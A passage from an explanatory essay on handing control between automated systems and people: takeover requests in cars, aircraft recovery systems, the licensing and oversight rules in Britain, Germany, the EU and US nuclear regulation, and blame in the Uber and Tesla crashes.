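| EU trains | No activity at the controls | 5 to 60 seconds | Stopped on the track |
| Regulation 157 cars | No answer to a takeover request | Normally at least 10 seconds | Stopped, often in a traffic lane |

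Of the systems in the table, cars have the least satisfactory safe state, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a serious hazard. That is a good reason to give the driver time to respond, but a car that waits too long may reach the place it can't handle.

### Silence that has a reason

Silence is weak evidence at first and becomes stronger as it continues. Suppose that one takeover request in 100 reaches a driver who can't act, and that the share of capable drivers who haven't yet answered halves every three seconds. (These numbers are invented.)

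| Time without an answer | Chance that the driver can't act | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9% | 278 m |
| 20 seconds | 51% | 556 m |
| 30 seconds | 91% | 833 m |

Most drivers who have not responded after ten seconds are still capable of driving but slow to react. It is therefore better to start with an action that is easily reversed, such as gentle braking, and leave the full stop until later. But if the car is only 300 metres from the point where the system can no longer drive, it has to stop even though the driver is probably still capable.

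Some capable drivers will never answer, perhaps because they can't hear the alarm or a sensor has failed to detect their hands. If one capable driver in 200 never answers, the chance that a silent driver can't act never rises above 67%, however long the car waits. A different kind of signal might solve this, such as a vibrating seat for a deaf driver.

Operators may also stay silent because they think the machine is doing well, as the King Air pilots did. A button for refusing the takeover would distinguish operators who would rather not take over from those who can't. But the distinction hardly matters if the machine can reach a good safe state. If a takeover request requires confirmation and the driver doesn't give it, the car stops whether the driver is asleep or reluctant.

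Leaving control with an operator who can't act is usually a worse error than taking over unnecessarily, because it may be impossible to correct. But a system that intervenes too readily creates other dangers and gives people a reason to switch it off. The designers of Auto GCAS accepted a thin margin above the ground to avoid these problems.

### Who may cancel, and when is the operator fit?

Anyone who can do the job should be able to cancel a mistaken takeover. A fighter pilot can interrupt an automatic recovery, and the pilot of a small aircraft can disconnect Autoland. But a confused person can also cancel a takeover that is needed, and a driver who has collapsed may fall against the wheel or the accelerator, which would trigger a simple override.

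Regulation 157 therefore lets drivers take control by holding the wheel after a takeover request only if the car also confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. They can also override the car by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. After the car has stopped by itself, it can't move off without the driver's input, and the automated system stays unavailable until the driver restarts the engine.

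These checks may show that someone is awake, but a person who is awake may not be ready to drive. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes an F-16 pilot who blacked out and was saved by Auto GCAS. The pilot remembered thinking, "I'm waking up from my bed", while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover, and took perhaps 30 seconds to bring the aircraft under control. Auto GCAS had no way to test the pilot's fitness, and handed control back when the ground was no longer a threat. It could do so because the aircraft had height to spare and the system could pull up again if needed.

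If the driver does not respond, the car can stop before handing back control, so that a driver who needs several minutes to wake up can take them at the roadside. Stopping is less useful in a live traffic lane, where the driver needs to move the car quickly. A system that detected that the driver had been asleep could require a longer wait, but it would need a safer place to stop.

For handovers while the car is moving, Inagaki and Sheridan suggest a period of haptic shared control as the driver begins to steer. The car could then gradually reduce its share of control if the driver's steering is steady, and take control back if it isn't. This tests the driver's ability to steer better than checking where they are looking. But it takes time, and it works only while the car can still drive well enough to correct the driver's mistakes.

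## How do licences and laws tie control to qualifications, and who answers for the result?

A car can detect whether someone is steering steadily, but not whether they know the rules of the road. Most laws therefore require people to qualify before they take charge of a machine. The laws differ in what people must prove and how much control a qualification gives them.

| Person | What they need | What they can do | Position in December 2026 |
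|---|---|---|---|
| "User-in-charge" of a self-driving car in Britain | A driving licence, and to be fit, awake and in the driving seat | Take over when the car asks | Not yet in operation |
| Technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle in Germany | Regular training and relevant experience | Approve manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle | In force |
| Overseer of a high-risk AI system in the EU | Competence, training, authority and support | Disregard, override or stop the system | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
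| Operator of a conventional US nuclear reactor | An individual licence, with regular retesting | Work the reactor's controls | In force |

### Britain's user-in-charge

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a role for someone who sits in a self-driving car and could take control but isn't doing so. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* says this *user-in-charge* must hold the right driving licence, be within the limits for alcohol and drugs, and stay awake in the driving seat. They don't have to watch the road. They can't use a mobile phone, but they can use the car's built-in screen, which switches off if the car issues a takeover request.

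The user-in-charge does less than an ordinary driver but needs the same licence, because they may have to drive at short notice. That licence may not be enough, since a normal driving test doesn't cover taking over from a car that has been driving itself. The drivers in Muslim and Itoh's experiment stopped crashing only after they had practised with the protection system. The department asked for views on whether users-in-charge need special training and how often they should take tests. Its call for evidence closed in March 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

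If a car never needs a human driver, a licensed company must oversee the journey instead. Every self-driving vehicle must have a company or individual that takes responsibility for how it drives. That company or individual must show good repute, sound finances and professional competence. Much of the burden of qualifying therefore moves from the person in the car to a company. Anyone who uses a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight commits an offence, and could go to prison for life if the vehicle kills someone.

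Nobody knows yet how well this will work. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the act, including the system for authorising cars, should be fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany allows driverless vehicles in areas that the authorities have approved. A technical supervisor must monitor the vehicle and deactivate it if it gets into difficulty, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. Under the legal text reproduced by the Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, a state inspectorate, the supervisor must be a human being but doesn't have to be on board.

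Suppose a parked lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to approve it, an arrangement at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but if it would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself to a safe state. This limit is sensible because the supervisor sees the road through cameras and may have been thinking about another vehicle a moment earlier.

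An early draft of the rules required supervisors to have an engineering degree. JD Supra's *German Federal Council clears the way* reports that Germany's Federal Council reduced this to regular training and relevant professional experience. The change is easy to defend, because a degree might help someone work out why a sensor had failed but wouldn't teach them to judge whether a vehicle can safely pass a lorry.

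There is little experience to show whether the lower requirement is safe. The law took effect in July 2021 and the detailed rules in July 2022, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024). But Bitkom, the digital industry's association, complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) ("Making the legal framework for autonomous driving fit for the future") that the move from testing to regular operation has stalled.

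### People who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 26, as reproduced in the European Commission's online guide, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to the principle that authority should match ability, but it goes further by requiring that overseers have enough authority. The rule that Flemisch and colleagues proposed in 2012 only stops them from having too much.

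The company that supplies the system has duties as well. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's guide, requires it to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Awareness may not protect people much, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper, argues that the act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer who gives an overseer two minutes per case can make careful checking impossible, even if the supplier has explained the system well.

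The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. The benefit is much smaller if the same blurred photograph misleads them both.

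The EU AI Act leaves open how much competence is "necessary". IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that firms point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show that someone has authority, but not that they are competent to use it.

Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same law weakened a separate duty on employers to ensure that staff understand AI. They now only have to take measures to support staff learning.

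These rules would cover some of a surgeon's tools, but not an airliner's autopilot or a car's lane keeping. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. When the EU updates those laws, it must take Article 14's design requirements into account, but it need not consider the duty to choose competent overseers.

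### Reactors that don't depend on their operators

In the United States, anyone who operates the controls of a conventional nuclear power reactor needs an individual licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or must be training under someone who has one. Senior operators need a higher licence, which gives them more authority. In an emergency, a plant may break the conditions of its own licence only if this is necessary to protect the public and a licensed senior operator approves.

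In October 2024 the commission proposed rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, that would tie operators' qualifications to how much a plant's safety depends on them. Some advanced reactors are designed to shut down and cool themselves without human action. If a plant's owner could show that it met the safety limits without human action, and that credible human mistakes couldn't defeat its protections, its operators would not need individual licences. The owner would train and test them under a general licence, using a programme that met the commission's requirements. Operators at other advanced reactors would still need individual licences.

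This is the clearest example of a regulator requiring less of operators when the machine does more of the work. But the qualifications depend on how much harm an operator's failure could cause, which isn't quite the same as how much authority the operator has. An operator with a less demanding licence could still shut down a self-protecting reactor, which is an important power. That is reasonable, because an unnecessary shutdown costs money but is usually safe.

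The argument depends on the engineers being right about what can go wrong. A test that covers only "credible" mistakes leaves out the unforeseen situations for which Billings wanted people in command. The 737 MAX is a warning, because Boeing made confident assumptions about both the machine and its pilots in its safety assessment. The comparison is limited, though, because a reactor that cools itself by natural circulation has fewer ways to fail than software that relies on one sensor.

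### Licences with limits

Many drivers get control in stages. Under a *graduated licence*, a new driver first drives with a supervisor and then alone with restrictions, such as a ban on driving late at night or carrying several young passengers. The restrictions end after a set period or at a certain age. Every US state has some version of this.

A Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) found that graduated driver licensing reduced crashes among 16-year-olds. In the first year, the median fall was about 15% for all crashes and 21% for crashes that caused injuries. These rates are per person, so some of the reduction comes from teenagers driving less, and it isn't clear how much comes from their driving better.

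Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that in US states with stronger graduated licensing programmes, the rate of fatal crashes was 26% lower among 16-year-olds but 12% higher among 18-year-olds than in states without the main restrictions. They found no clear difference for ages 16 to 19 combined. One explanation is that people who drive less at 16 have less experience at 18. Another is that some teenagers wait until 18 to get a licence, when many states let them skip the restrictions. If so, extending the restrictions to older beginners might work better than abolishing them.

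Other licences depend on a driver's record. Since July 2026, courts in Virginia have been able to order some drivers convicted of serious speeding to fit a *speed limiter* instead of suspending their licences. The device uses the car's location to find the speed limit and stops the driver from exceeding it. Washington State has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2029. Like Japan's voluntary licence for cars with safety devices, these laws restrict the car so that the person can keep driving, but the driver doesn't choose the restriction.

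It's too early to know whether the limiters prevent crashes. The closest evidence comes from ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. A review for the US Community Preventive Services Task Force found that interlocks reduced repeat arrests for drink-driving by a median of 67% while they were installed. After they were removed, the arrest rate returned to about that of drivers who had never had one. The benefit of a court-ordered speed limiter may also last only while it is in the car.

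The rule that authority should not exceed ability does not account for how people choose to use their authority. A repeat speeder who drives at 110 mph may have excellent control of the car, but the court still takes away some of their authority because they choose to drive that fast.

### Who answers for what the car does?

The 1968 road convention required drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, so it was natural to hold them responsible. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) point out that the convention's requirement continues "or to guide his animals". A rider guides a horse without choosing every step, and the horse can refuse to walk into a ditch. Flemisch and colleagues say this wording opened a loophole for cars that a person controls less directly.

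Governments also changed the convention itself. Since March 2016 it has allowed systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they meet UN technical rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. Under an amendment in force since July 2022, the requirement for a driver counts as met while an automated driving system is in use, if the system complies with technical rules and with the national law on its operation. Each country still decides who pays or goes to prison after a crash.

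Britain protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge has not committed an offence. They are still responsible for other things, such as being sober and paying tolls.

The user-in-charge loses this protection if the car has properly asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out. Someone who sleeps through the request could therefore be prosecuted for what the car does next. They are still protected if the car was supposed to deal safely with a user who didn't respond, but the car failed to do so. If the defence produces enough evidence to raise this possibility, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

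The act also protects a person whose car hands back control just before a crash, if the offence results from what the car did earlier. The protection does not apply if their own driving after the handover fell below that of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". Protecting the person fits Inagaki and Sheridan's argument that it may be unwise to blame someone who had full authority but almost no time to use it.

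It is still undecided how much time people need to take over. The act requires a takeover request that users with disabilities can perceive and a takeover period long enough for the person to prepare, but it doesn't specify the period in seconds. The UN's minimum of ten seconds might be too short, since people in UDV's experiment took longer than that to check the mirror and speedometer.

The standard of the "careful and competent driver" is the same for less able drivers. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), England's Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the same standard as an experienced one. This breaks the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, but with good reason, because the injured person needs compensation however inexperienced the driver was, and the driver's insurer can pay. The argument is much weaker for criminal punishment, which no insurer can take on for the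 driver.

### Two crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator on board was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone. The board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

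Uber had made that operator the main safeguard. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The board also criticised it for doing too little to stop operators from becoming complacent. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

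The operator's blame didn't clearly exceed their ability or authority, since they could have watched the road and braked. However, Uber had authority over the braking system, the staffing and the supervision, and it escaped criminal liability. The rule proposed in 2012 doesn't count this as a fault, because it limits how much responsibility a person should bear but doesn't require everyone with authority to bear some.

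The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly controlled. The term only partly fits the Uber case because, although people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, watching a television programme on a phone is a choice.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for another crash. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot had gone through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

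| | Share of the blame | Consequence of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 67% | None, because the driver had already settled |
| Tesla | 33% | About $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages |

Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible and said it would appeal. The driver could override the car's speed and had done so, if only by accident. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep drivers attentive, and had exaggerated what the system could do. Only Tesla controlled these things. Giving the driver most of the blame and Tesla a substantial part seems reasonable, given what each could have done differently.

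The contrast with Arizona is partly because a civil jury can split the blame into percentages, while a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. Uber also settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no civil jury had to divide the blame for her death.

### Responsibility without ability

Hardly anyone would excuse a drunk driver for a crash, even if the driver was unable to avoid it. Read strictly, though, the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability would make drivers less responsible the more they drank. In their 2018 account of *meaningful human control*, summarised by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven blame the driver for choosing to drink despite knowing they would have to drive. The driver's responsibility therefore depends on their ability when they made that choice.

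English courts make a similar distinction. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a lorry driver with low blood sugar crashed into a shop. The Court of Appeal found that he wasn't negligent, because he didn't know about the condition impairing him. A surgeon who drives home after a night shift is usually closer to the drunk driver, since people generally know when they've been up all night, even if they underestimate how badly it affects them.

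The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. People worried that a weapon might select and attack targets so quickly that nobody could properly be said to have decided to kill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as a commander's duty to spare civilians. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for using it.

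Giving a person a button to press doesn't by itself meet either condition. Most 737 MAX pilots could stop MCAS but had never heard of it, so they couldn't have understood it. The people at Boeing who designed and approved it are better candidates for having that understanding. An automatic brake could meet both conditions without anyone approving each use, if it responds to what drivers and pedestrians need and its designers understand its limits.

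"Meaningful human control" is still vague as a legal standard. The US military's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is at least as open to argument. A court could more easily check whether an operator had completed the right training, or had ten seconds to respond, than whether their control was meaningful. But an organisation could pass such checks and still leave one exhausted person to watch too many screens.

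### Certificates that go out of date

A licence shows that someone passed a test or completed a number of hours, but it does not show what they can do today. Many of the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues struggled with failed instruments despite long experience.

Licence holders usually have to take regular tests. US airline captains normally take a flying check every year, with another check or simulator training in between. Reactor operators take an operating test every year and must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their licence active. Anyone who falls short has to spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking charge again. The shift requirement addresses lack of recent practice, the problem that *Flying the Needles* identified in pilots.

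A simple calculation shows how much testing can achieve. Suppose a fraction u of operators become unfit each year and stay unfit until a test catches them. Tests take place every T years, and each one catches a proportion d of the people who are unfit. On average, someone who becomes unfit waits T/2 years for the next test, plus another T years for each test that misses them. The share of licensed operators who are unfit at any moment is then roughly

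u × T × (1/d − 1/2).

With u at 2%, this gives:

| Time between tests | Test catches half of unfit people | Test catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9% | 3% |
| 1 year | 3% | 1% |

In this example, a perfect test every three years does as well as a mediocre one every year. The numbers are invented, and the formula ignores fit people who fail by mistake. It also assumes that an unfit person who passes one test is as likely as any other unfit person to fail the next. If a test never covers the skill that a person has lost, they will pass it however often they take it. Airlines that rehearse the same few failures year after year may have this problem.

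Even an excellent test can't account for fatigue, which comes and goes between tests. Testing people at the start of every shift would still miss those who tire later, so the law has to rely on limits on working hours, people's own judgement, or machines that monitor them while they work.
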